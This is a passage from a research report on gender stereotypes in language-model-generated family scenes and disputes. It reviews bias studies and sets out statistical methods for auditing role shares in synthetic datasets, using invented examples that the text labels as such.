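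These conversations show that one older model strongly associated homework with maths, but not whether it would make the helper a mother or a father, or the struggling child a son or a daughter. One published example begins "Hey Dad", but Ye and Gao say they set both genders at random. They didn't report results by gender.

Other datasets of conversations between parents and children have the same limitation, because their designers decided who the parent would be:

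- Tabarsi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTalkCoach*, generated 1,495 conversations about sexual health. They specified the parent's role and the child's gender, which gave them 762 mothers, 733 fathers and almost equal numbers of sons and daughters.
- Harada, Kimura and Inoshita (2025), in *Role-Playing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Support Framework*, created 30 Japanese conversations, with studying among the topics. They set the parent's gender and gave each parent a harmful expectation, such as one about grades or about how boys should behave. Any stereotypes may therefore be intentional.
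- Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, wrote 25 scene summaries by hand for a model to turn into conversations. All 25 have a mother and none has a father. She folds laundry, bakes cookies, mops up bathwater and explains where the moon goes during the day.

### An existing dataset that could help

TinyDialogues, a dataset of about 130,000 conversations, could provide part of the answer about homework. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) generated it with a 2023 version of GPT-4 for *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* Their program randomly picked one or two people to talk with the child from a list that included "mom", "dad" and, for older children, "teacher" and "friend". As a result, mothers speak 8.4% of the lines and fathers 8.2%. In the real transcripts that the team used for comparison,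 mothers speak 45.7% and fathers 3.9%, but those recordings were made to study language and aren't a representative sample of family life.

The program picked the parents at random and supplied three words and a type of conversation, such as an explanation or an argument, but GPT-4 chose most of the content. A researcher could therefore count how often homework comes up with mothers and with fathers, and in which school subjects. About 53,000 of the conversations involve a 10- or 15-year-old, so there should be thousands with each parent. However, the prompts didn't give the child's gender, and a conversation with only one parent can't show which parent the model would choose if both were at home.

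### Tutors and students

Tutoring prompts can contain stereotypes too. In *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025), the instructions for a simulated maths lesson describe the tutor as a "soft-spoken empathetic man" and refer to the student, who has the wrong answer, as "she". The study compared languages, not genders, so the detail mattered little for its purpose. But anyone who reused the prompt to create training data would get a man correcting a female student's maths in every lesson.

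Other research examines how models treat students rather than whom they cast as the helper. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) cites earlier evidence that hints about a student's gender can change the tone and style of feedback on otherwise equivalent requests. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) tested whether tutoring changed with students' demographic details in general. For nearly every model, differences in how tutors recognised mistakes were especially large in chemistry and physics. A simulated parent might show similar differences when helping a son or a daughter, but neither study tested parents.

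### The smallest useful experiment

About 400 short scenes from one model would be enough for a first measurement. The prompt would describe a mother and father with the same job and hours, both at home with their ten-year-old twins, a boy and a girl. It would say that one twin is stuck on homework and one parent helps, and the model would choose the parent, the child and the subject. The children would be twins because an older sibling would have harder homework.

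Models might favour whoever the prompt mentions first, so the researchers would use four versions of the prompt, with either parent and either twin first, and generate 100 scenes from each. With 400 scenes, the margin of error for each share would be at most about five percentage points. If fathers helped in 60% of the scenes, the share would clearly differ from an even split and would be the reverse of the pattern in American families.

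The researchers should also count each combination of parent and child. If fathers helped only sons and mothers helped only daughters, each parent could still help in half of the scenes and each child could need help in half. Both totals would look balanced even though the model had paired each parent with a child of the same gender.

If the model nearly always chose maths, as Mixtral did, there would be too few scenes about other subjects to compare. A follow-up could request 400 scenes about maths and 400 about reading. If the daughter was the one who needed help in 65% of the maths scenes but only 40% of the reading scenes, the model would be associating girls with difficulty in maths rather than with difficulty at school in general.

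## Whose side do models take in disputes over chores and children?

When a husband and wife disagree, language models tend to side with the wife. This is consistent with the task-assignment experiments, in which models gave women the stereotypically female jobs. A model writing a scene chooses who washes the dishes, but a model judging a dispute is told who washes them and assesses whether that person has a fair complaint. The same model could have Laura wash the dishes in every scene and still agree with her every time that Daniel should help.

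Models' verdicts can also end up in synthetic data, since a simulator may have a model settle an argument between two characters, and a generated family conversation often needs an outcome. The evidence in this section comes from short disputes, Reddit posts and one invented divorce, not from household scenarios.

### Who is right about the dishes?

The most direct evidence, now dated, comes from *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Levy, Adler and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote 29 disputes between spouses about subjects such as chores, childcare, money and sex, and asked 13 models which spouse was right. The prompts never stated the spouses' gender but used ten popular women's names, ten men's names and ten gender-neutral names, such as Robin and Charlie. Each dispute appeared in 20 versions for each of nine pairings of name types, so every model received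 5,220 prompts. If a model wouldn't choose, the researchers reworded the question until it did, so the results include no neutral answers.

In one dispute, the first spouse wants to watch TV after dinner and the second wants help washing the dishes. A verdict for the first spouse scores −1 and a verdict for the second scores +1. S(a,b) is the average score when the first spouse's name comes from group a and the second's from group b. The bias in favour of group a over group b is

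B(a,b) = S(b,a) − S(a,b)

Suppose a man wants to watch TV and a woman wants help, and the model sides with her in 18 of 20 versions. S(man, woman) is then (18 − 2) / 20 = 0.8. When the names are exchanged, so that the man wants help, the model sides with him in 14 of 20 versions, and S(woman, man) is (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4. The bias towards women, B(woman, man), is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

This imaginary model usually supports whoever wants help, but the subtraction removes that preference and leaves only the effect of the names. The model sides with the person who wants help 90% of the time if that person is a woman and 70% if that person is a man. B is always twice this difference, so a gap of 20 percentage points gives a B of 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2.

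All 13 models favoured women over men. B ranged from 0.218 for Llama 2 70B to 1.269 for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, or from about 11 to 63 percentage points. Every model favoured people with gender-neutral names less than women but more than men. But when the researchers had ten of the models label the neutral names as male or female, nine labelled most of them male, so the results for neutral names may partly reflect models assuming the person was a man.

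Levy and colleagues repeated the test on nine models with 80 disputes written by GPT-4, ten for each of eight topics. All nine favoured women again, although Llama 2 13B barely did (0.032). For GPT-4o, the results for individual topics changed a lot:

| Topic | B(woman, man), 29 disputes | B(woman, man), 80 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.000 | 0.760 |
| Chores | 0.300 | 1.220 |
| Childcare | 0.575 | 0.690 |
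| Money | 0.060 | 0.290 |
| All eight topics | 0.386 | 0.740 |

The zero for cooking comes from only two disputes, one about what time to have dinner and one about how much to spend on restaurants, and neither is about who should cook. The chores figure comes from four disputes. GPT-4o's overall preference for women is therefore much better established than its preference on any one topic.

Levy and colleagues also concluded that safety training can reduce the bias. Their evidence comes from a series of related OpenAI models. B was 1.269 and 0.969 in two models without explicit safety training, and 0.624 in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had it. They acknowledge that no two of their models differed only in safety training. Among the nine models from other companies, the average B is 0.43 for the four without safety training and 0.45 for the five with it, so the benefit doesn't appear outside OpenAI's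 models.

Newer evidence suggests the opposite. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of the open model Qwen3 and found harsher replies to men than to women. Training the model to follow instructions often widened this gap, and neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning removed it.

### Dividing the children's time after a divorce

In a Czech study, *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of the divorce of Adam and Eve, who both work full time and have a daughter and a son. The models had to say what percentage of time the children should spend with each parent under Czech law, which is gender-neutral on this point. A second version called the couple Parent 1 and Parent 2.

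Each prompt gave one parent one of nine problems. The researchers ran every combination 20 times on Meta's Llama 3.3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 2,880 answers, 2,494 were usable. The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem.

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, treated with medication | 47.4% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 48.6% |
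| Injecting heroin | 15.0% | 12.9% | 18.6% | 16.1% |
| Heavy drinking | 30.2% | 32.5% | 28.4% | 30.1% |
| Secret debts | 48.1% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
| Gaming most of the night | 39.4% | 43.5% | 40.6% | 41.9% |
| Physically harming the children | 2.6% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Physically harming the other parent | 22.2% | 39.4% | 25.4% | 24.7% |
| Controlling the children's social lives | 35.9% | 45.0% | 37.1% | 39.2% |
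| Moving the children to Prague without consent | 43.2% | 63.5% | 46.1% | 59.2% |

Eve received more time than Adam for every problem except heroin, but the names don't explain the whole difference. After a move to Prague, Eve got 20 points more than Adam, and Parent 2 got 13 points more than Parent 1. Eve and Parent 2 had both taken the parental leave and earned slightly less. The models may have inferred that Parent 2 was the mother, or they may have favoured the parent who had done more of the childcare, which is a legitimate reason.

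The largest gaps depend heavily on Claude Haiku 4.5, and some of its figures look wrong. It gave Eve 51% of the parenting time when she had depression and 30% when she drank heavily, but 67% when she regularly left bruises on the children. Even a strong preference for mothers wouldn't explain why a violent mother gets more time than a depressed one. Some of the percentages may belong to the other parent. For instance, Eve got 68% when she was violent towards Adam. Reversing the two shares would give her 32%, close to the 30% that Parent 2 got. This is hard to check because the researchers generally didn't keep the models' full answers. Averaged over the other three models, Eve's advantage shrinks from 17 points to 5 when she harms the children and from 17 to 9 when she harms the other parent.

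Other research does suggest that models take violence by women less seriously, but the effect is smaller. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) swapped the genders in 475 Reddit posts about relationships. OpenAI's model identified partner violence in 16.2% of the posts when a man mistreated a woman and in 12.2% when a woman mistreated a man. For the other three models, the difference was between 0.5 and 3.4 percentage points.

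The Czech results also contain several exceptions. GPT-5 nano gave Adam more time than Eve after a move to Prague (59% against 55%). Gemini gave him slightly more when the problem was drinking or harming the children. Llama split the time equally for depression and secret debts, whichever parent had the problem. It gave Eve slightly less time than Parent 2 on average across all nine problems, although the paper's text says every model gave her more.

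Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and descriptive. They report no tests of statistical significance and don't claim that gender caused the differences. Every prompt included a serious accusation or a health problem, so the study can't show how models would divide the children's time in an ordinary divorce.

In real Czech cases, sole custody for mothers fell from 86.6% in 2012 to 64.5% in 2024, while custody for both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. For milder problems such as depression, the models' roughly equal splits were more balanced than these real outcomes.

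### Correction or stereotype?

Models may favour women because they side against male dominance, as when a husband gives orders or leaves his wife with all the work. Nobody had instructed the models to be fairer to women, so a prompt didn't cause them to overcorrect.

Levy and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that models treat relationships as a female domain. If models treat home and children as women's business, they give a wife's opinion about them more weight, and siding with her rests on the same stereotype that assigns her the cooking.

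A "female domain" could mean one where women have the duties or one where they have the authority. The chore disputes fit the first meaning badly, though the second could still be true. In one dispute, a spouse wants help with the laundry and the other thinks the first should do it. A model that considered laundry a woman's duty would side less often with a woman who wanted help than with a man who did. But averaged over the four chore disputes and all 13 models, the bias was 0.621 in women's favour.

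Models might also simply be protective of women, at home or anywhere else. The three explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | Resisting male dominance | Home as women's domain | General protectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husband claims authority, or the couple just disagree | Women favoured more when he claims authority | Little difference | Little difference |
| The couple disagree about bedtimes, or about which car to buy | Women favoured on both | Women favoured on bedtimes only | Women favoured on both |
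| The dispute is at home, or with a stranger | Women favoured mainly at home | Women favoured mainly at home | Women favoured in both |

Levy and colleagues' data allow a rough version of the first comparison. In 16 of their disputes, the first spouse has the traditional husband's role, and models tended to side with the other spouse, even when that spouse had a man's name. The models might be siding against unreasonable behavior rather than resisting male dominance, because the husband's role is often plainly unreasonable. In one dispute he comes home drunk and wants sex, and in another he insists that his spouse stay at home with the children.

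The bias towards women's names should then have been larger in these disputes than in the 13 where neither spouse had a traditional role. For most models it was smaller, but the figures are unreliable. Text-davinci-002's overall score of 1.269 is higher than its scores on both the traditional disputes (0.675) and the others (1.246), which is impossible if the overall score is an average of the two.

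Evidence from outside the home supports the idea that models are generally protective of women. Si and colleagues gave ten recent models 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour, each told once by a man and once by a woman. The models placed full blame on men more often than on women, by 23 percentage points in conflicts between partners and by 6 points in public conflicts, such as a colleague stealing credit for someone's work.

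In the prompts about couples, changing the narrator from a man to a woman also changed the partner from a girlfriend to a boyfriend, whereas the prompts about public conflicts never gave the other person's gender. The larger gap between partners may therefore reflect this difference in the prompts rather than a difference in how models treat relationships.

The other person's gender can influence whom a model blames more than the narrator's does. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) varied the two genders separately in 11,270 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When both people were men, GPT-5 mini blamed the narrator in 14% of cases. Making the narrator a woman lowered this to 13%, while making the other person a woman raised it to 23%. The pattern held in all four models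 and persisted when the researchers left out disputes in romantic relationships.

The models were only slightly more lenient towards women, but much harsher on people in conflict with them. The models also rated the women in these conflicts as more vulnerable and less in control of the situation than men in the same position. Sharma and colleagues link this to benevolent sexism, a protective attitude that treats women as dependent and in need of care, though they say it can't explain the whole effect.

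The tendency appears even in questions that don't involve housework or marriage. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 whether it would be acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Six found abusing a man significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.5's average acceptability rating was 6.10 for abusing a man and 1.04 for abusing a woman. But three models gave the same answer every time, whoever the victim was, so a designer can't assume that a particular model has this bias.

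Models that are protective of women in general could be even more so in disputes about the home, but the evidence is mixed. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the harsher treatment of people in conflict with women was 5 to 7 points stronger in disputes about housework for two of the four models, with no clear difference for the other two. Disputes about children made no clear difference in any model, and the effect was weaker in all four for disputes labelled "family". Levy and colleagues found a larger bias towards women for childcare (0.671) than for money (0.369), as an effect of the home would predict, but the bias was largest for disputes about friends (0.851) and smallest for cooking (0.346).

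None of these studies compared matched disputes about bedtimes and cars. If a model favoured the wife on bedtimes but the husband on cars, protectiveness alone couldn't explain the difference, and the case for a domestic stereotype would be much stronger.

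## How can stereotyped roles be measured in a generated dataset?

No published study appears to have audited a large set of generated families for who does which chore. The methods for doing so already exist, mostly in research on how models treat jobs and names and on how researchers classify text. An audit could put them together in this order:

1. Fix the list of tasks.
2. Write several versions of the prompt.
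3. Randomise the order of the parents' names.
4. Run a swap test, and a version that calls the parents Parent 1 and Parent 2.
5. Record who does each task.
6. Have people check a sample of those records.
7. Compare the role shares with a reference distribution.

A hypothetical company tests smart-home devices with generated data, so it has a model write one weekday evening for each of 400 American households with a mother, a father and two children. Both parents work full time, and the prompt specifies that one of them cooks dinner but not which one. The mother cooks in 352 of the 400 evenings, or 88%. The company assumes that in similar real families, the mother cooks 65% of the time when one parent cooks. All of these figures are invented.

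### Choosing the tasks

The auditor should list the household tasks before reading any output, because someone who reads first may pick the tasks that look most lopsided. Each task should be narrow, such as "cooks dinner" or "irons", and match a survey category so that the dataset can be compared with the survey's distribution.

Broad activity categories can completely hide how housework is divided. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared days simulated by five models from 2024 and early 2025 with those of 4,307 people in the American Time Use Survey. Given descriptions of similar people, the models divided the 1,440 minutes of a typical day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and "other". The real people spent an average of 349 minutes on "other", which has to include cooking, cleaning and childcare because they don't fit the other categories.

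The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic, such as age, sex or marriage, shifted time between the categories, for the real people and for each model. Sex accounted for only 6.8% of the total mismatch between models and people, but this is weak evidence about housework because the "other" category covers many different tasks. For example, 349 minutes of "other" could be a simulated woman's cooking and washing up or a simulated man's fence mending.

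The models also gave the "other" category much too little time, often close to none. Role shares would not show this error, because mothers can do 88% of the cooking in a dataset where hardly anyone cooks. An audit should therefore record how often each task happens as well as who does it.

### Testing full evenings

A quicker test might check whether the model continues "The person washing the dishes is" with a male or a female word. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, found that short tests like this are a poor guide to longer writing. Their short test measured, for 40 jobs, how likely a model was to follow a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or female word. The longer tasks were to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and short passages for English learners.

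The researchers scored every task in three ways: its distance from an even split, its overall lean towards men, and its agreement with job stereotypes. Seven models took both the short test and the longer ones. The nine rank correlations between the short and longer tests averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. With only seven models, even 0.57 could be due to chance, and the study can't rule out a modest relationship.

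Results on the longer tasks were also barely correlated with one another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories could therefore write unbalanced schedules. The models are now old and the tests were about jobs, but the results still give the company a reason to audit full evenings, written with the prompt it will use.

An audit should also use the same temperature that was used to generate the dataset. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lowering the temperature to reduce noise can also change the average result.

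### Wording and name order

The wording of a single prompt can affect the results, so the company writes ten versions and uses each for 40 households. If the mother cooks in 70% of the evenings from one version and 99% from another, the report should give that range along with the 88%.

None of the versions should mention gender roles or fairness. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) had six open models choose pronouns for people with a given physical feature, such as long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an explicit instruction, as tests usually do. On average, these changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another, typically from "he" to "they". Small changes to prompts from earlier studies also often shifted or even reversed the measured bias. A prompt that asks whether the mother or the father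 cooks might therefore measure how a model behaves in a test of gender bias, which may differ from how it writes about a family's ordinary day.

The order of the names can affect a model's choice more than their gender does. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested five small open models by having them choose which of two names better fitted a sentence. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times those of choosing the second. Changing the gender of the names shifted the odds by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.2.

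Odds of 2.5 to 1 in favour of the first name are enough to invalidate the cooking audit. If every prompt said "Laura and Daniel", a model with no gender preference would have Laura cook in 71% of the evenings, and it would seem to amplify the 65% reference. Putting Daniel first in a random half of the prompts would bring her share back to 50%. Name order may matter less in a whole scene than in an artificial choice between two names, but it is easy to randomise.

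The models also tended to prefer older and more popular names, so the company should choose mothers' names that are about as old and as common as the fathers'. It should use many pairs of names so that no single pair determines the result.

### Swapping the parents

The 88% could reflect the parents' schedules rather than their gender, for instance if the mother usually got home first. To find out, the company generates all 400 evenings again with the names exchanged, so that Daniel has Laura's job and hours and she has his. Suppose these are the results:

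| Who cooks in the original and in the swapped version | Households |
|---|---|
| The mother in both | 300 |
| The father in both | 20 |
| The parent with the same job and hours in both | 80 |

When the parents' jobs and hours were swapped, the cooking moved with the job and hours to the other parent in 80 households and stayed with the same parent in the other 320. If gender had no effect, mothers and fathers should each have kept the cooking in about 160 of those 320, but mothers kept it in 300 and fathers in 20.

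McNemar's test, a standard method for matched pairs, compares these two numbers and ignores the 80 households where the swap made no difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free program for comparing model evaluations that includes this test. The size of the effect is easier to describe in percentages. Someone with Laura's job and hours cooks in 88% of the evenings as the mother and 18% as the father.

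The swap doesn't show whether the label "mother" makes the model more likely to assign cooking to a parent or the label "father" makes it less likely. A third version that calls the parents Parent 1 and Parent 2 could help separate these effects. If the parent with Laura's job and hours cooked on 52% of the evenings in that version, the two labels would have moved the share by similar amounts in opposite directions. If the figure was 85%, most of the effect would come from the label "father" lowering the share.

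But the model may still assign a gender to a parent when the names are removed. It may infer one from a detail such as parental leave, as models may have done in the Czech custody study, or write "she" in the second sentence. The auditor should record any pronouns and assign each number to each set of job and hours equally often. The odd labels may also make the prompt look more like a test. This version is therefore useful as a comparison but can't replace the swap.

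### Shared and unstated tasks

The example has been unusually tidy, because the prompt required one parent to cook. A prompt that just asked for a family evening would also produce parents who cook together and sentences such as "dinner was on the table by seven". Suppose the company generated 500 evenings this way. The mother cooks alone in 352, the father cooks alone in 48, both cook in 60, and the text doesn't say who cooked in 40. The mother's share now depends on the counting rule:

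| Counting rule | Calculation | Mother's share |
|---|---|---|
| Only evenings with one cook | 352 / 400 | 88% |
| Shared cooking counts as half for each parent | 382 / 460 | 83% |
| The mother cooks, alone or with the father | 412 / 460 | 90% |
| The mother cooks alone, out of all evenings | 352 / 500 | 70% |

The right rule is the one that matches the reference distribution. If the reference is a time-use survey that counts everyone who cooked that day, the third rule should be applied separately to mothers and fathers. Their shares can then add up to more than 100%.

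The auditor also needs a rule for small contributions, such as a father who chops one onion. The 40 evenings where the text doesn't say who cooked should stay in a separate category. If a person or a model labels the mother as the cook on those evenings, the audit will partly measure the stereotypes of that person or model.

### When a model does the recording

For a dataset of 40,000 evenings, the company would probably have a second model record who does what. That model will make mistakes, and it may make more of them for one parent than for the other. *Correct-Detect* (2025), which tested how well models work out whom a pronoun refers to, reports that models were less accurate on sentences with female names and pronouns than on those with male ones, while people were about equally accurate on both.

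A sample checked by people makes it possible to correct for such mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that needs two error rates. Here, one is the percentage of mother-cooked dinners that the model records correctly (its sensitivity), and the other is the same percentage for father-cooked dinners (its specificity). The corrected share is

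(recorded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% had counted the mother as the cook on 352 of the 400 evenings, or 88%. The corrected share is (0.88 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or about 92%, which means the mother cooked on about 367 evenings. The model would have correctly identified about 349 of those and mistaken the father for the mother on about 3 of the other 33, which gives the 352 it counted.

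In this case the mistakes had hidden part of the imbalance. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a model to identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings, and correcting the model's mistakes similarly widened the gap between the cities with the highest and lowest shares, from 28 to 39 percentage points.

Mistakes can also make a rare role look more common than it is. If fathers iron in 2% of scenes, and a model catches 90% of those but wrongly identifies a father ironing in 3% of the others, the measured rate will be 4.7%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that a correction for these mistakes will be wrong if the error rates come from a convenient sample that isn't typical of the dataset. The people checking the company's records should therefore read a random selection of evenings rather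 than, say, the shortest ones.

Labelling thousands more evenings with a model may add little precision. If people checked 200 random evenings, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points for the corrected 92%, even if the model had labelled a million. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 3.8 points. If the model were right 99% of the time for both parents, the margin would fall to 1.4 points. If the dataset has only 400 short evenings, people could reasonably label them all.

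The instructions for the recording model should be final before anyone looks at the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from social science and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a few versions of the instructions, a researcher could find a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Mistakes were most common for borderline results, so a finding of 70% against 65% is more at risk than one of 88%.

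### Comparing the share with real families

The 88% comes from a sample, and another 400 households would give a slightly different figure. Its standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400), or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 85% to 91%, well above the assumed 65%.

There are several ways to express the gap:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
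|---|---|---|
| Difference | 88% − 65% | 23 percentage points |
| Ratio | 0.88 / 0.65 | 1.35 |
| Odds ratio | (0.88 / 0.12) / (0.65 / 0.35) | 3.9 |

The difference is the easiest measure to understand. The ratio shows that generated mothers cook 1.35 times as often as real ones, but the gap looks much larger in the ratio for fathers, who cook only about a third as often as real fathers (12% against 35%). The ratio for mothers also cannot exceed 1.54, which a model would score if its mothers cooked every dinner.

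The odds ratio avoids both problems because it has no ceiling and the imbalance is 3.9 whether the auditor starts from mothers or fathers. But readers easily misunderstand it, because 3.9 does not mean that mothers cook 3.9 times as often as fathers. Reporting the two percentages next to any of these measures prevents most confusion.

Each task needs its own comparison. A single score for all tasks, like the one Borah and Mihalcea used, can't show whether cooking or repairs caused the problem, and opposite errors can cancel out within it.

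The reference figure is uncertain too. If the 65% came from a survey of 300 couples, it would have a margin of error of 5.4 points, and the difference would be 23 points, give or take 6. It could matter more if the two figures measure different things. For days when only one of two full-time working parents does kitchen work, the American diaries are consistent with a mother's share anywhere from 69% to 100%. Since 88% falls within that range, it wouldn't demonstrate amplification.

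### How many households are enough?

A smaller audit can detect a large gap. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of noticing if the true share is 75% rather than 65%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where *p*₀ is the reference and *p*₁ is the share to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.65 and 0.75, the answer is about 169 households. Detecting 70% instead of 75% would take about 700, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Comparing two generators with each other, one at 65% and the other at 75%, would take about 330 households from each, since both figures would then be estimates.

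These numbers are much larger than the minimum for a valid test. NIST suggests at least five expected cases of each outcome, which requires only 15 households when the reference is 65%. A test on 15 households would usually miss a ten-point gap.

The 169 households must also be independent. Suppose the company had generated only 50 families and written eight evenings for each. If the mother always cooked in 44 families and never in the other six, mothers would again cook on 352 of 400 evenings. But when the same person always cooks in a family, evenings after the first add no information about who cooks. The evidence is therefore 44 families out of 50, and the interval widens from 85–91% to about 79–97%.

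Real datasets usually fall between these extremes, with some families taking turns. Miller recommends a "clustered" standard error, which grows as the results within a group become more alike. On one reading test, where many questions were about the same passage, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error. Chandrahas's program serves a similar purpose by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole groups, which here would be families rather than evenings.

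Besides the family, the prompt version and the pair of names matter, because evenings that share either one may also resemble one another. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a name-swap study of Japanese job applications, accounted for grouping by résumé, model and pair of names, and still found that female candidates scored higher than identically qualified men.

Families that are meant to be different can also be near copies of each other. Lum and colleagues checked for this by measuring the similarity of 10,800 outputs and reading the most similar groups themselves. They found enough variety, but a company whose dataset has 400 households named Miller might not find enough in its own data.

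### Testing many tasks at once

If the company tests 20 tasks at the 5% threshold and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if every role share matches the reference. An auditor who reported only the most striking task could therefore report a stereotype in most datasets, including ones that have none.

Holm's method, which Chandrahas's program also includes, makes the threshold stricter. The auditor sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the model matched the reference. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, the next below 0.05 / 19, and so on until one fails. A p-value of 0.03 for homework help would normally count as significant, but under Holm's method it would count only if the other 19 tasks had already passed.

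The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the tasks the audit flags, so it is better suited to a first search for problems that someone will then check with new households.

Either method must include every comparison the auditor made, even those left out of the report. When Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant after he corrected for all 36 possible pairs. The 23-point gap for cooking in the company's dataset would easily remain significant, because with 400 independent households it is almost ten times the standard error.

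## Should generated families match real ones?

An audit might show that mothers cook in 88% of a company's generated evenings and 65% of real ones, but whether the company should aim for 65% depends on what the dataset is for. The company could match real families, divide tasks equally between mothers and fathers, or include every kind of family in equal numbers.

The table shows what each target could mean for 1,000 generated households. All the figures are invented, including the real distribution in the "Match" column.

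| Who usually cooks | Match | Divide equally | Cover evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother | 600 | 400 | 250 |
| The father | 200 | 400 | 250 |
| The parents take turns | 150 | 150 | 250 |
| A grandparent or teenager | 50 | 50 | 250 |

The case for matching is that data standing in for real families should resemble them. Matching also means the dataset's maker doesn't have to decide how families ought to live.

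Equal division makes more sense if people or programs will treat the families as examples to follow. *Aligning VLM Assistants with Personalized Situated Cognition* (2025) describes training data for assistants that work with images. The paper defines "mother@home" and "father@home" as roles that share chores, childcare and family emergencies fairly, and reports that quality control found biased content in fewer than 1% of cases. But roles can still be stereotyped when workloads are equal, for example if mothers do all the cooking and fathers spend the same number of hours doing all the repairs and gardening.

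The argument for covering every kind of family comes from Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*. They point out that rare users often cause the worst failures in a product, and that a dataset with realistic proportions contains few of them. They developed a program that writes varied groups of 25 personas, and had a model answer questionnaires as each persona. On ten new questionnaires, the answers scored 0.82 for coverage of the possible range, against 0.73 for personas drawn from a dataset based on US demographics. The questionnaires were about traits and preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would produce varied households.

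Paglieri and colleagues add that a dataset with full coverage can later be resampled to match any distribution. In the table, keeping all 250 households where the mother cooks and discarding 583 of the others would produce the real proportions. Resampling the matched dataset to get full coverage is harder, because it has only 50 households where a grandparent or teenager cooks.

All three targets would have mothers cooking on fewer than 88% of evenings, so the company could start reducing that figure before choosing a target. Bed-making in generated pictures is a similar case. Girrbach and colleagues found that Flux, a family of image generators, mostly showed women making beds, although earlier research on married couples had classed this as a shared chore.

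### Simulating a survey

A simulated survey should match the people it represents, including their mistakes. Anthis and colleagues distinguish between bias that makes a simulation misrepresent people and social bias that those people hold themselves. If English people have a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of English people will reproduce it.

In the Italian survey of couples, partners often disagreed about who organised things at home. At least one partner in each of these couples is probably wrong, but a simulation of the survey should still have couples disagree about as often. If a model made every couple agree, its families might look fairer, but the data would be a worse simulation of the survey.

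Correct role shares aren't enough, either. Anthis and colleagues warn that a simulation can include more people from an underrepresented group and still make them all alike. If fathers cooked in 35% of generated families and every one of them joked about burning the garlic bread, the fathers would be too much alike even if the 35% were correct. Anthis and colleagues recommend that researchers report whether each bias they find makes a simulation more accurate, less accurate or neither.

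A simulation that is accurate on average may still be poor at showing differences between men and women. In the largest test that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4, a 2023 model, predicted the average results of 70 American survey experiments well, with a correlation of 0.85. It was much worse at predicting how those results varied with characteristics such as gender, and a survey about housework depends on differences of that kind.

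### Does matching repeat an unfair arrangement?

One objection to matching is that it copies an unequal division of work into new data. If mothers do most of the cooking largely because of social norms, as the British research suggests, generating a million realistic families adds many more examples of the norm. Readers may absorb the norm, and other models may learn it from the data.

The usual argument for matching real families is that equal ones would hide the inequality that many simulations are meant to study. Suppose a government wants to know whether longer paternity leave would lead fathers to do more housework. If the simulated parents already split the housework equally, the leave has no gap to close, and the policy will wrongly appear pointless.

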